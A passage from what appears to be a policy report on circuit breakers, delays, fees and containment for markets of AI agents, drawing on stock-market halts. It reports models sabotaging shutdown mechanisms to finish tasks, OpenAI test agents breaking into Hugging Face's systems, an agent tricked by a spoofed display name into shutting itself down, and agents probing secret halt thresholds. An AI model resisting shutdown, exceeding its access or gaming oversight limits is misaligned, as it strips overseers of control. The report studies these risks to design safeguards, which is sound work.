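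According to *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015), about 60% of the day's halts came while prices were climbing back from their lows. Those halts slowed the recovery. Suppose a fund whose holdings are worth $48 a share has fallen to $30 when trading stops. If each auction can raise the price by at most 10%, and trading stops again after each one, the price needs five auctions and 25 minutes to get back to $48, and anyone who sells in the meantime gets less than the shares are worth.

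These faults had fairly simple remedies. The index company began using prices from all exchanges, which fixed the delay that had kept the market-wide halt from working. The New York Stock Exchange allowed a wider range of reopening prices and longer auctions when buy and sell orders were out of balance. The MWCB Working Group found that in March 2020, funds on exchanges with such auctions were less likely to stop again soon after reopening than funds on other exchanges.

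### China's four days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices the year before. A move of 5% in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rule the next day, after it had been in force for four trading days.

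China's design made the magnet effect likely. After the first halt, traders knew that another fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next morning. The US thresholds of 7% and 20% are 13 points apart. Chen also argues that more volatile markets need wider thresholds, but China chose tighter ones than the United States.

*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a study of the two days, found that the halts delayed price adjustment and increased volatility and speculation. Two days in one week of nervous trading can't show how much of the fall the rule caused. They are still the most persuasive real-world case of a magnet effect, because the market moved so quickly from the first threshold to the second on both days.

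*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) adds some evidence that separate controls can reinforce each other. It studied a small group of shares that reached their individual price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the ceiling's pull on a share's price was six times as strong when the market index was within 3% of triggering its circuit breaker.

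### The four US halts of March 2020

As Covid-19 spread in March 2020, the S&P 500 fell 7% below its previous close on four days, each time triggering a market-wide trading halt. These were the first such halts in the United States since 1997.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | down 8.0% | down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | down 9.6% | down 9.5% |
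| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | down 12.2% | down 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | down 9.8% | down 5.2% |

The exchanges halted trading in all 9,000-plus US shares and funds on time on each of the four days. All the S&P 500 shares reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices soon became less volatile than before the halt. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. It found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. The index fell 6.1% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and 12.2% on 16 March without reaching 13%. On all four halt days it kept falling past 7% after trading resumed, so prices had not just gathered at the threshold.

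This evidence is weaker than the confident conclusion suggests. The exchanges were assessing their own rule, and nobody knows what prices would have done without the halts, because the first minutes after the opening are usually the most volatile. A magnet effect would make the market more likely to reach a threshold, but not certain to, so one or two near misses can't rule it out. The halts also can't show what happens near a 20% fall, where the market would close for the day and the incentive to sell early should be strongest.

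Chen looked at the same month and saw no obvious signs of a broken market as the fall in prices approached 7%. He told Vereckey that the market "probably would have been fine without the trading halts". The two views don't differ much, because Chen doesn't claim the halts did much damage and the Working Group can't show they were necessary. The exchanges showed they could stop and restart the whole US market in an orderly way, which nobody had tried since trading became fully electronic.

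The halts ran into minor problems in the options and futures markets. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts had begun. CME, which didn't receive the automatic signal, learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped its futures by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in those minutes, and CME let the trades stand.

### Circuit breakers and AI-driven trading

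In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund advised authorities and exchanges to consider whether to change their circuit breakers and margin rules to deal with flash crashes that AI-driven trading might cause. It didn't propose new thresholds. The Bank of England's November 2026 warning about shorter response times concerns the stage before a trading halt.

The magnet effect is a reason to be cautious about lowering thresholds in response to faster falls. Some simulated harm, such as the falls of about 2% in the main version of Kohli's simulation, would be well below the present thresholds.

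Changing what triggers a halt may be more useful than tightening the existing trigger. Using a mathematical model, *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) found that a halt weakens the magnet effect if it is triggered by how much prices are swinging rather than how far they have fallen. Chen wants regulators to look for direct evidence that trading has become disorderly. One possible measure is the number of bids in the order book, since almost none were left before CME's pause in 2010.

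When the traders are AI agents, a halt may also serve one of its two purposes better than the other. A language model can easily reconsider a sale in five minutes, but if it rereads a fake headline like those in Wang and Saxena's experiments, it will presumably make the same decision. A pause would help mainly by giving a person time to discover that the headline is fake, or other buyers time to arrive.

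### What these tools depend on

Market-wide halts and price bands work only if trading can't move elsewhere. US shares trade on many exchanges, but all of them follow the same halt messages, and the futures exchange, CME, takes part by agreement. The minute CME took to respond in 2020 shows that even one loosely connected exchange can weaken a halt. Crypto exchanges had no such agreement in October 2025.

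Exchanges also need a price they can all trust. In August 2015 the rule, the halt messages and the exchanges' systems were all ready, but the market-wide halt did not happen, only because one number was out of date. The Working Group noticed a similar weakness in 2021. The company that calculates the S&P 500 ran three data centres, but no independent firm could take over if the company itself failed.

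Limits on single traders also require a reliable way to tell who is trading. An exchange accepts orders only from its members, and each member must know its customers and answer for their orders. A trader whose broker has cut it off can't easily come back a minute later under another name. The SEC could fine Knight because it knew which firm had sent the orders.

Finally, somebody needs the authority to impose the rule on every venue, because an exchange that halts alone loses business to rivals that stay open. The SEC approved common rules for the share and options exchanges, and the exchanges must test them regularly. As each halt approached in March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with the other exchanges, the regulators and the clearing houses that settle their trades, using a contact list it had prepared beforehand.

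## How a circuit breaker for agent markets could work

Stock-market circuit breakers rely on common rules, a trusted price and known traders, and most agent markets have none of these. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a breaker for these markets that responds in steps. It would start by raising fees or limiting the rate of requests for the fastest agents or for one part of the market. If that failed, it could pause all non-essential activity. An August 2026 report for the Australian government by Reid and colleagues recommends similar steps for platforms that several organisations share.

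Neither publication reports a test. The only experimental evidence comes from two simulations of share trading, by Kohli and by Wang and Saxena, and it may not apply to markets for translations or model inference. Tomašev and colleagues also assume a sandbox economy, an agent market separated to some degree from the human economy, where an operator can see every transaction. Many of the difficulties with their breaker arise in markets without such an operator.

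### What to measure

A breaker triggered only by prices would miss much of the trade between agents, because many of their prices are fixed or private. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that it could also be triggered by a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or by one group of agents taking an abnormal share of a resource. Reid and colleagues propose monitoring the rate at which buyers' agents switch sellers across marketplaces and the total that agents draw from a shared resource.

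Each of these signals can have an innocent explanation. A company may buy a large share of the available inference because it has many customers. The three wallets that paid themselves millions of times in November 2025 would have tripped a breaker that counted x402 payments, although nothing was wrong with anyone else's trades.

A more direct sign of danger is that agents are acting alike, but no single platform can see this, and platforms won't hand over their clients' trades. Kohli shows that a total is enough. Suppose 100 agents each buy or sell one unit a day. If they decide independently, purchases and sales mostly cancel, and the net total is typically about 10 units either way. If they all do the same thing, it is always 100. Kohli's measure is

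effective number of agents = N² / average of the squared daily total

where N is the number of agents. Independent agents give 10,000 / 100 = 100, and identical agents give 10,000 / 10,000 = 1. An average squared total of 5,000 gives 2, roughly Kohli's estimate for today's AI wealth managers.

Platforms can compute such a total without revealing their own part of it. Say the net figures on platforms A, B and C are 5, −2 and 7. Each pair of platforms agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. If the secret numbers are 40 for A and B, 25 for A and C, and 13 for B and C, the platforms send in 70, −29 and −31. Nobody can work out a platform's figure from its number alone, but the three numbers add up to the true total of 10. Kohli's protocol also scales each client's trade to that client's usual size, caps it, and adds random noise to the total, so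 that nobody can work out what one client did. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting he tried, the noise changed the effective number by only 0.2% in the median case.

The same totals can help predict trouble. Kohli built an index from the size of swings in agents' combined orders, the volatility of public prices, and an estimate of how far orders move prices. He measured it in the first half of each of 240 simulated economies to forecast the worst falls in the second half. In the 80 economies he held back for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation between economies, compared with 23% for the agents' share of the market and none for the concentration of model providers. The economies all came from Kohli's own model, so the index may do worse on real trading data.

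### Where to set the threshold

Kohli also tested a breaker that trips when the agents' combined orders pass a set share of a normal day's trading volume, regardless of how similar the agents are. It then caps those orders at a lower share. He compared three versions of this breaker with an unprotected market in which agents managed 5% of all shares. The worst falls in the table are those the agents' own trading caused.

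| Breaker | Change in the worst falls | Share of days in force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trips at 10% of volume, caps at 5% | −59% | 54.4% |
| Trips at 20%, caps at 10% | −35% | 14.6% |
| Trips at 30%, caps at 15% | −27% | 10.2% |
| Trips at 20%, caps at 10%, with slower and more varied selling | −63% | 0.7% |

The tightest version works well on its own, but it is in force on more than half of all days, so it is in effect a permanent speed limit. The combination in the last row also spreads each order over five days and varies the clients' selling rules, and its breaker acts on fewer than two trading days a year. Varying the selling rules achieves most of the reduction by itself, so the breaker is mainly a backstop.

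None of these versions measurably affected clients' welfare, which Kohli calculated from their returns, risk and trading costs. When he replayed share prices from the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, the agents deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points without the combination and by 2.5 with it, although the second figure is very uncertain. The simulation favors the breaker because every agent obeys the cap and none can take its orders to another market.

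#### Keeping the threshold secret

Stock exchanges publish the thresholds for their circuit breakers, but both proposals would keep theirs secret. Tomašev and colleagues expect capable agents to stay just under any limit they know, for example by spacing out a burst of purchases. They want the triggers changed over time and kept secret, like the checks in a financial audit. Reid and colleagues give the same advice for breakers that protect shared resources.

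Secrecy may also weaken the magnet effect, since nobody can rush to trade just ahead of a limit they don't know. However, agents could soon discover a secret threshold that never changes. If it lies between zero and 1,000 purchases a minute, an agent that halves the range with each attempt can find it in about ten attempts.

Keeping the thresholds secret mainly hurts honest principals, who can't design their agents to stay within an unknown limit and can't tell after a halt whether the operator applied its own rule. An operator could reduce both problems by publishing what each step of the breaker does and how trading resumes, and by disclosing old thresholds after replacing them.

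### Who or what triggers it

A breaker that has to act within seconds can't wait for a person. Tomašev and colleagues accept that automated overseers may need permission to stop agents, alongside independent human overseers with the power to intervene.

The breaker shouldn't depend on the agent's own model. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), law professor Perez cites an experiment with 13 models in which some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was moved into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above the user's. Perez cautions that these scenarios were artificial. A benchmark built from realistic situations found resistance in about 16% of cases.

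Other agents stop too readily. In a case Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. In a market, a competitor could use the same trick to remove a rival's agent.

Controls outside the model can deal with both problems. A model only produces text, such as a request to pay $40, and an ordinary program carries it out. Whoever controls that program can revoke its payment key or cut its connection, whatever the model writes next. These controls can also verify who is ordering the stop.

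Wang and Saxena looked for such controls in 15 published designs for trading agents that run on language models. No paper described a way to halt trading without first waiting for the model. Seven of the designs came with code, but none of that code enforced a position limit or a stop-loss (a rule that sells a holding once it has lost a set amount) outside the model. The missing limits are less worrying because none of the seven releases can place a real order. Anyone who connects one to a broker has to write the code that places orders and can add limits there. A US broker's pre-trade limits would also apply, but they might not stop thousands of agents from each selling a small holding.

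When Wang and Saxena simulated a market hit by a fake headline, the price-band pause that US exchanges use for individual stocks didn't start in any of 300 runs. The agents' orders may have arrived within the 15 seconds that the rule allows for a price to recover. Automatically freezing orders without waiting for the model, combined with hard loss limits outside the model, prevented the crashes. The result held in 15 variations of the settings, but like Kohli's, it is limited because the agents had nowhere else to trade.

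### What the breaker stops

Perez argues that an agent can be stopped at many points, which many different people control, and that the phrase "kill switch" hides this. A stop can revoke an agent's identity and authorisations, take away its tools, or act on the computing hardware. The table applies this idea to the tool maker's purchasing agent.

| Where the stop acts | Who can do it | What it stops | What can continue |
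| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program that runs the agent | The tool maker | The agent's next actions | Jobs it has handed to other agents |
| Payment key | The tool maker or its wallet provider | New payments | Bargaining, and promises to pay |
| Payment facilitator | The facilitator | Payments it relays | Payments through another facilitator |
| Registry | The registry's operator | New introductions | Trade with known sellers |
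| Seller's server | The seller | Purchases from that seller | Purchases from everyone else |
| Access to the AI model | The model's provider | All agents that depend on that access | Agents that can switch models |

Only the first two target a single agent, and they help little if a thousand principals each have to act. The facilitator and the model's provider can stop many agents at once, including agents that are working properly. A breaker that follows the tiered proposal would first stop the smallest group that includes the fault.

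Higher fees, the mildest step, won't stop every fault. A one-cent fee on a $0.30 payment may discourage an agent instructed to save money, but an agent stuck in a loop will pay the fee and empty its wallet slightly sooner. Rate limits work on both kinds of agent.

#### Legal power and technical means

A person may have the ability to stop an agent or the right to stop it, but not both. Perez examined this gap in about 1,400 cases of harm from the AI Incident Database. Two language models from different companies classified each case under rules fixed in advance. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases that remained in the analysis.

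Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, the missing element was mostly legal authority for economic harms such as fraud, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and for systems that act autonomously. A faulty purchasing agent causes economic harm and acts autonomously, so either could be missing. A payment facilitator could refuse payments from a thousand faulty agents, but it may have no duty to do so and no contract that allows it. A regulator may have power over a company but no way to freeze its wallet on a public blockchain.

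Existing law does little to fill the gap. Perez surveyed 40 AI laws, policies and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping AI systems. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems, but it doesn't specify who may order a halt or on what evidence. Perez proposes a duty to keep the means of stopping in working order wherever a stop is possible, an emergency power for public authorities over the infrastructure that agents run on, and a right for supervisors to get the evidence they need. No country has tried this combination.

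### What happens to half-finished deals

A halt can interrupt a deal at any stage. Suppose the tool maker's agent has paid $40 for a translation. The translator's agent has hired another agent to check the safety warnings, and that agent has paid for a technical dictionary. If the market halts at that moment, the tool maker has no translation, the translator owes money for a check it may never receive, and the checker owns a dictionary it doesn't need.

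Perez compares such cases with chemical plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the leak it was meant to prevent, so operators shut down in a set order. A market could similarly refuse new deals but let existing ones finish, except those that involve the agent under suspicion. Tomašev and colleagues point out that somebody has to keep track of the work an agent has handed to others, or a halt will miss that work.

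The cost of letting deals finish depends on how long they take:

unfinished deals = deals per second × seconds needed to complete each one

If a thousand agents together make 100 purchases a second and each purchase takes five seconds to deliver, about 500 are unfinished at any moment. They are worth $150 in total at $0.30 each, or $150,000 at $300 each. Letting them finish matters little compared with the 60,000 purchases the agents would make if the halt came ten minutes late. But if delivery took a day, more than eight million purchases would be in progress, and letting them all finish would largely defeat the purpose of the halt.

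When a halt begins, the operator also needs to know which deals are firm and which offers are still open. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents send a structured statement of the terms before they commit. They intend this to protect against misunderstandings, but it would also let the operator tell the two apart. The rules should state that open offers lapse during a halt, because otherwise a seller could accept one that the buyer's agent cannot withdraw.

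### How trading resumes

Most market-wide halts in US share trading end after a fixed time, whether or not anyone has found the cause of the fall. Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, full trading would resume only after overseers had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. This avoids restarting a faulty market, but it could keep an entire market closed while experts disagree about the cause. Knight Capital's engineers, for example, were still looking for the fault in their trading system after half an hour. A reasonable compromise would be a short fixed halt that overseers could extend only if they gave a reason.

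None of the 40 instruments Perez surveyed fully explains when a stopped system may start again. He gives one recent example of a staged return. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, citing a way to get around their safeguards. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the method.

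Halting an agent market would also create a backlog. If a thousand agents each place an order every ten seconds, 60,000 orders will be waiting after a ten-minute halt. Sending them all when trading resumes could trip the breaker again. The operator could cancel the waiting orders and readmit a tenth of the agents each minute. Stock exchanges clear their backlogs with an auction, but that requires many people trading the same thing. An auction would work for electricity or inference, but not for a one-off item such as a Finnish manual.

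### A breaker in the energy market

The energy example shows how much a cap on activity can do without a full halt. Every buyer's agent in the example rushes to the cheapest of three sellers. Each seller raises its price by one cent when it has more than half the buyers and lowers it by one cent when it has fewer than a fifth.

Suppose A, B and C start at 10, 10.2 and 10.4 cents as before, each with a third of the buyers, and a breaker lets only a random tenth of the buyers' agents change seller each minute. Each minute, the cheapest seller keeps 90% of its previous share and gains ten percentage points, so A's share rises to 0.9 × 33.3% + 10% = 40% in the first minute.

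| Minute | A's share | B's share | C's share | A's new price | B's new price | C's new price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 46.0% | 27.0% | 27.0% | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 51.4% | 24.3% | 24.3% | 11.0 | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 46.3% | 31.9% | 21.9% | 11.0 | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 41.6% | 38.7% | 19.7% | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 37.5% | 34.8% | 27.7% | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.4 |
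| 7 | 33.7% | 31.3% | 34.9% | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| 8 | 30.4% | 28.2% | 41.4% | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| 9 | 27.3% | 25.4% | 47.3% | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 24.6% | 22.8% | 52.6% | 11.0 | 10.2 | 10.4 |

Without the breaker, the prices after ten minutes would be 8.0, 6.2 and 6.4 cents, two of them below the sellers' cost of 7 cents. With it, all prices stay between 9.4 and 11 cents, even if the calculation runs for an hour, and no seller has to supply the whole market one minute and nobody the next.

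The cap leaves the sellers' rules as they were, so customers keep drifting from one seller to another. It also costs households money. In the fourth minute, 46% of them pay A's price of 11 cents although B charges 10.2. If A began to cheat its customers, it would take 22 minutes for nine-tenths of them to leave. In each of the ten minutes, more than half the agents would move if they could, so there would never be a reason to switch the breaker off.

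Timing matters even more. If the breaker starts one minute late, every buyer has already moved to A. The cap then holds most of them there while A's agent, which still has more than half the market, raises its price every minute. By the tenth minute A charges 17 cents and still has 39% of the households, while B and C have cut their prices to 4.2 and 4.4 cents to attract customers who can't move. This is much worse than having no breaker. The breaker would therefore have to cap switching before the rush starts, or also freeze the sellers' prices.

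### Agents that go elsewhere or try again

The energy breaker works because one operator controls all switching. Many agent markets have no such operator, and halting trade in one place can leave it running everywhere else. Reid and colleagues propose their breakers for platforms with agreed rules, and say that open environments have no central authority that could run one.

A halt on one platform can also spread to others. Suppose three marketplaces each handle 1,000 orders a minute and halt when orders rise 40% above normal. One halts because of a fault, and its customers' agents split their orders evenly between the other two. Each now receives 1,500 orders a minute, 50% above normal, and halts too, although neither had a fault.

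Kohli's private totals would help with part of this problem. A supervisor could add up activity across all the platforms and send every platform the same signal at the same time. Orders that moved from one platform to another wouldn't change the total. But each platform would still have to obey the signal, and a platform that refused would gain the others' customers. The totals also leave out any trade directly between two agents.

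Agents may also respond to a halt by resending the same order, because they can mistake a refusal for an ordinary network failure, for which resending is usually the right response. A breaker should therefore return a standard message that trading has stopped, with the earliest time to try again, and the program that runs the model should enforce the wait.

Even without a common authority, each participant can block activity on its own systems. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A seller or payment facilitator could also block suspicious agents before anyone knew who owned them. This would protect that business, but the agents could still target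 others.

### Sabotage and false alarms

A breaker that trips when activity surges gives a dishonest company a new way to hurt a competitor. To double the average rate of x402 payments on Base, the company would need to pay itself about 20,000 times an hour. It would keep the money and usually pay no network fees. A one-cent fee on each payment would raise the cost to about $200 an hour, which is still cheap if the attack closes a rival's market on its busiest day.

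Limiting each account's effect on the measurement would make sabotage harder. Kohli's protocol caps each client's contribution to the total for privacy reasons, and the same cap would prevent one large account from tripping the breaker. Someone could still trip it by opening ten thousand accounts, so the breaker's reliability also depends on checking who owns each account.

Noise added to the totals to protect privacy can also cause false alarms. When Kohli simulated his breaker with totals from only 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise made it active on an extra 23 days in every 100. The breaker reduced the worst falls by 24%, compared with 41% for one that used exact totals. With ten million clients, the noise no longer mattered.

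A false alarm blocks purchases that people need. Tomašev and colleagues would exempt essential activity from a full pause, but they don't define "essential". A hospital's order for blood supplies clearly qualifies. An agent that buys inference for the hospital's booking system is harder to classify, and most sellers would claim to be essential if this kept them open. An operator would have to decide in advance what counts as essential, who can challenge a halt, and who pays for a mistaken one.

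### Failures that look calm

Some failures produce no burst of activity that could trip a breaker. If pricing agents learn to keep prices high together, trade continues at an ordinary pace. Reid and colleagues propose automatically suspending selling agents whose prices move in step. But honest energy sellers will also raise their prices together when wholesale electricity becomes more expensive. Suspending two of three sellers would leave the third with no competition, so customers could pay more than the colluding agents charged. An alert that leads to an investigation seems better than an automatic halt.

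In a payment gridlock, every agent waits to be paid before paying others, so a breaker that counts transactions would detect low activity. Halting the market would only prolong the gridlock.

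## Slowing the market or keeping it separate

A circuit breaker acts only after something has gone wrong, which may be too late. Other measures apply to every trade. Some slow agents down with a compulsory wait or a small fee. Others keep agents' trade partly separate from the rest of the economy, so that a crash there does less harm outside. None of these measures needs a threshold to trigger it, but they all burden honest traders every day.

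### Waiting periods

A required delay is a wait between an agent's decision and the moment it takes effect. Reid and colleagues recommend such delays because they give providers, regulators and other agents more time to respond. A clearance period starts later, once two agents have agreed on a deal, and a principal can cancel the deal until it ends. Neither helps anyone notice a fault sooner, so the halt delay stays the same, but both lengthen the intervention window. The money a principal can't get back becomes

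money lost = payments per second × value of each × (halt delay − waiting period)

or nothing, if the waiting period is longer than the halt delay. The faulty purchasing agent that ordered a $40 translation every ten seconds cost its company $8,400 in 35 minutes. With a 20-minute wait, only the 90 orders from the first 15 minutes would be final, at a cost of $3,600. With an hour's wait the company could cancel all 210.

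A cancellation during a required delay doesn't affect the translator, because it hasn't received the order yet. During a clearance period, the translator has a deal it may lose, so it must either postpone the work or risk doing it unpaid. Only the required delay slows a feedback loop, because other agents can't react to a price until it takes effect. If the two booksellers' programs could change prices only once every ten minutes, a $100 book would cost about $200 after 35 minutes.

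*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives an example of a required delay on a blockchain. An agent submits a $50,000 trade that can't take effect for 64 blocks. Five blocks later its owner, warned that somebody may have tampered with the agent, cancels its trading rights. The cancellation becomes final 20 blocks after that, before the trade can take effect, so the trade fails. On Ethereum, which adds a block every 12 seconds, the full delay would be about 13 minutes, and the owner would have to cancel within about the first nine. An automatic alarm could meet that deadline, but the tool maker's employee, who needs 35 minutes, could not.

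A cooling-off period can also help when the bargaining was slow. Reid and colleagues describe a company that mistakenly authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers instead of $10,000. The company corrects the limit during several days of negotiation, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes the deal above the new limit. A cooling-off period would let the company cancel. Requiring the agent to check its authority again just before it commits would prevent the overspending.

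Delaying a transaction helps only if someone uses the time to check it. *RAILS* (2026) proposes a clearing step in agent commerce that separates the questions to answer before settlement, such as whether the agent had permission, what it did, and whether that met the obligation. A payment can be technically valid even if the service was defective. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) describes a blockchain program that holds the buyer's stablecoins until an operator sees evidence of delivery, and an arbiter can rule on a challenge. However, the seller's own order system determines whether delivery took place, so the protocol offers little protection against a dishonest seller.

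Clearance periods have drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong. A buyer's agent that can cancel for an hour can keep looking for a cheaper offer, so sellers will charge more to cover the deals they lose. Waits also add up when one deal depends on another. If a translator's agent won't hire a checker until its own deal is final, and the checker won't buy a dictionary until the translator's order is final, two one-hour periods delay the dictionary by two hours.

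### What finance learned from slowing down

Stock exchanges have debated compulsory waits for more than a decade, mainly because continuous trading rewards whoever is first. Suppose a market maker offers 100 shares at $10.00 and news raises their value to $10.05. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while ten fast firms try to buy. If all 11 are equally fast, it succeeds one time in 11 and otherwise loses $5. It recovers such losses by offering all investors slightly worse prices. Every firm has to spend money on speed to keep up, though all would be better off if none did.

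The economists Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions in 2015 to end this race. An exchange would collect all the orders that arrive within, say, a tenth of a second and match them at one price. The market maker would usually have time to cancel. If it didn't, the ten firms would have to outbid one another, which would push the price to about $10.05. Budish, Cramton and Shim also studied data on E-minis and SPY, the fund that follows the same index. They found that a typical chance to profit from a gap between the two prices lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit per contract hardly changed, despite the competition to trade faster. A later study, which Aldridge summarises, found in London Stock Exchange messages that such races were frequent and made up a substantial share of trading.

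The US exchange IEX instead delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. This "speed bump" gives IEX time to update the prices of waiting orders before a faster trader can exploit them. It makes speed less valuable, but it doesn't make human oversight any easier, because a supervisor who needs ten minutes would require a delay about 1.7 million times longer.

The best evidence on the drawbacks of batch trading comes from Taiwan's stock exchange. It matched orders every 25 seconds, shortened the interval in stages to five seconds by 2014, and switched to continuous trading in 2020. According to research that Aldridge cites, shares in small and medium-sized companies then became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, while the largest companies' prices improved only marginally. Faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller shares lost more. Budish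 and colleagues proposed far shorter intervals than five seconds, so Taiwan's experience doesn't refute their proposal. But batches did the most harm to thinly traded shares, and what agents sell one another is typically thinly traded too.

For agents, a batch would mostly reduce the fastest seller's advantage. If a platform held all offers for ten seconds, a careful translator with a better offer would compete on equal terms with one who answers in half a second. Language models already take seconds to reply, so the wait would matter little. Matching everyone at a single price would still suit only interchangeable services such as inference.

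#### Fees and transaction taxes

A fee on each interaction changes the halt delay or the intervention window only if it makes agents trade less. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tiny taxes on dealings between agents to discourage them from bargaining by brute force or flooding sellers with requests, though they concede that this has risks. At one cent a message, an agent that sends five messages to buy a translation pays five cents, while one that sends 10,000 pays $100. At the same rate per payment, the three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times would have owed $270,000.

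But most x402 payments on Base are for ten cents or less. A one-cent fee on a purchase of a tenth of a cent is ten times the price, and the same problem kept the web's payment code unused for decades. Tomašev and colleagues also describe a fee that depends on harm. An agent adding an entry to a shared database would pay a high fee if the entry repeated 95% of what was already there, and a low one if it was new. This kind of fee avoids discouraging useful trade, but someone has to work out how to measure the harm for each kind of resource.

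Taxes on share trading have had discouraging results. Sweden introduced one in 1984 and doubled it in 1986, to 2% for a purchase and sale together. The economist Steven Umlauf found that prices became no less volatile and that 60% of the trading in the 11 most active Swedish shares moved to London. Sweden abolished the tax in 1991. France introduced a 0.2% tax on purchases of large French companies' shares in 2012. In a 2017 study, Colliard and Hoffmann found that trading fell, but saw no sign that the tax had improved the market by driving out harmful traders. The tax applied only to shares that a buyer still held at the end of the day, so the fastest traders paid little of it.

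How easily traders can avoid a tax on trades depends on how the government collects it. Sweden taxed trades that went through Swedish brokers, so investors could avoid the tax by using foreign ones. Britain's stamp duty applies to British companies' shares wherever people trade them, and it has lasted for centuries in one form or another. By analogy, a fee collected by an agent marketplace would push trade to other marketplaces, while a fee built into the payment token would be harder to avoid.

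### The sandbox economy

*Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper, calls agent markets sandbox economies. It classifies them by how they begin and by how easily money, goods and problems move in and out of them.

| | Mostly closed borders | Open borders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned | A simulation such as Microsoft's marketplace | A supervised pilot in which agents allocate real resources |
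| Spontaneous | Agents that happen to have trouble paying people and ordinary firms | Agents that simply join the human economy |

"Virtual Agent Economies" predicts that, unless somebody intervenes, markets of AI agents will emerge unplanned and closely connected to the human economy. No single company controls the boundary between the two. If three manufacturers agree to keep their purchasing agents inside a supervised market and one then lets its agents buy more cheaply outside, the other two have a reason to do the same.

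Tomašev and colleagues note that a completely closed market would be safe but useless, because agents create value only by affecting the world outside. Any channel through which an agent can deliver something useful can also let failures spread outside the market, which they call the leakage problem. They propose a border with a limited number of monitored channels and human checks on what leaves, but they admit that a large volume of requests could overwhelm the people doing the checking.

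One proposed barrier is a separate currency for agents. Suppose agents hold credits worth $5 million and the operator lets owners exchange at most $100,000 of them for dollars each day. If the credits crash, exchanging them all would take 50 days, so people have weeks to decide whether to close the exchange. The owners still lose money, and a hospital whose agents buy inference with credits could lose its booking system within minutes, even if no one exchanges credits for dollars. A separate currency limits financial contagion but doesn't prevent the loss of services people depend on, and it protects less as more of the economy uses it.

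The team recommends first testing these markets on narrow tasks, such as running a university campus's electricity grid, a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water supply. These pilots would show how agents behave with real resources, but the results may not apply to markets that strangers can join.

### General capability through trade

Tomašev and colleagues give a second reason for a border. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a network of limited agents that trade skills. In their example, an agent writing a financial report asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends. It then combines the results into a report that no single agent could have written. Specialists are often cheaper than one very capable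 model, so companies have a reason to build many of them, and protocols like A2A make them easier to combine. If such a network could eventually handle most kinds of task, nobody would have designed or tested it as a whole, and it might be unclear when it became general.

There are several reasons to doubt this hypothesis. Errors accumulate as work passes between agents. If each of ten handovers succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about 60% of the time. The agents in the market experiments contacted few sellers and promised the same goods twice, which doesn't suggest smooth cooperation. Many agents also run on the same few models, so they may have less to teach one another than the hypothesis implies. Tomašev and colleagues answer that agents also differ in their tools and data. That seems right, but access to a database is a narrower advantage than a new ability.

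Single models may also become capable enough to do the work alone before these markets develop. According to the paper, most models could complete only software tasks that take a skilled person less than three hours. METR, a research group that measures this, put one newer model at 16 hours or more in May 2026. A capable enough model has less need to hire specialists, although it might still do so to save money.

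Another difficulty is that the claim becomes trivial if agents in the network may hire human experts, because they can already do almost anything with that help. Tomašev and colleagues reply that the network would still count in a weaker sense if agents set the goals and people did only narrow jobs. They see an advantage in such a network because overseers can watch and restrict transactions between agents more easily than they can interpret one model's internal reasoning. That holds only if the transactions pass through a market that somebody can observe, which a border is meant to ensure.

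### How much a person should have to approve

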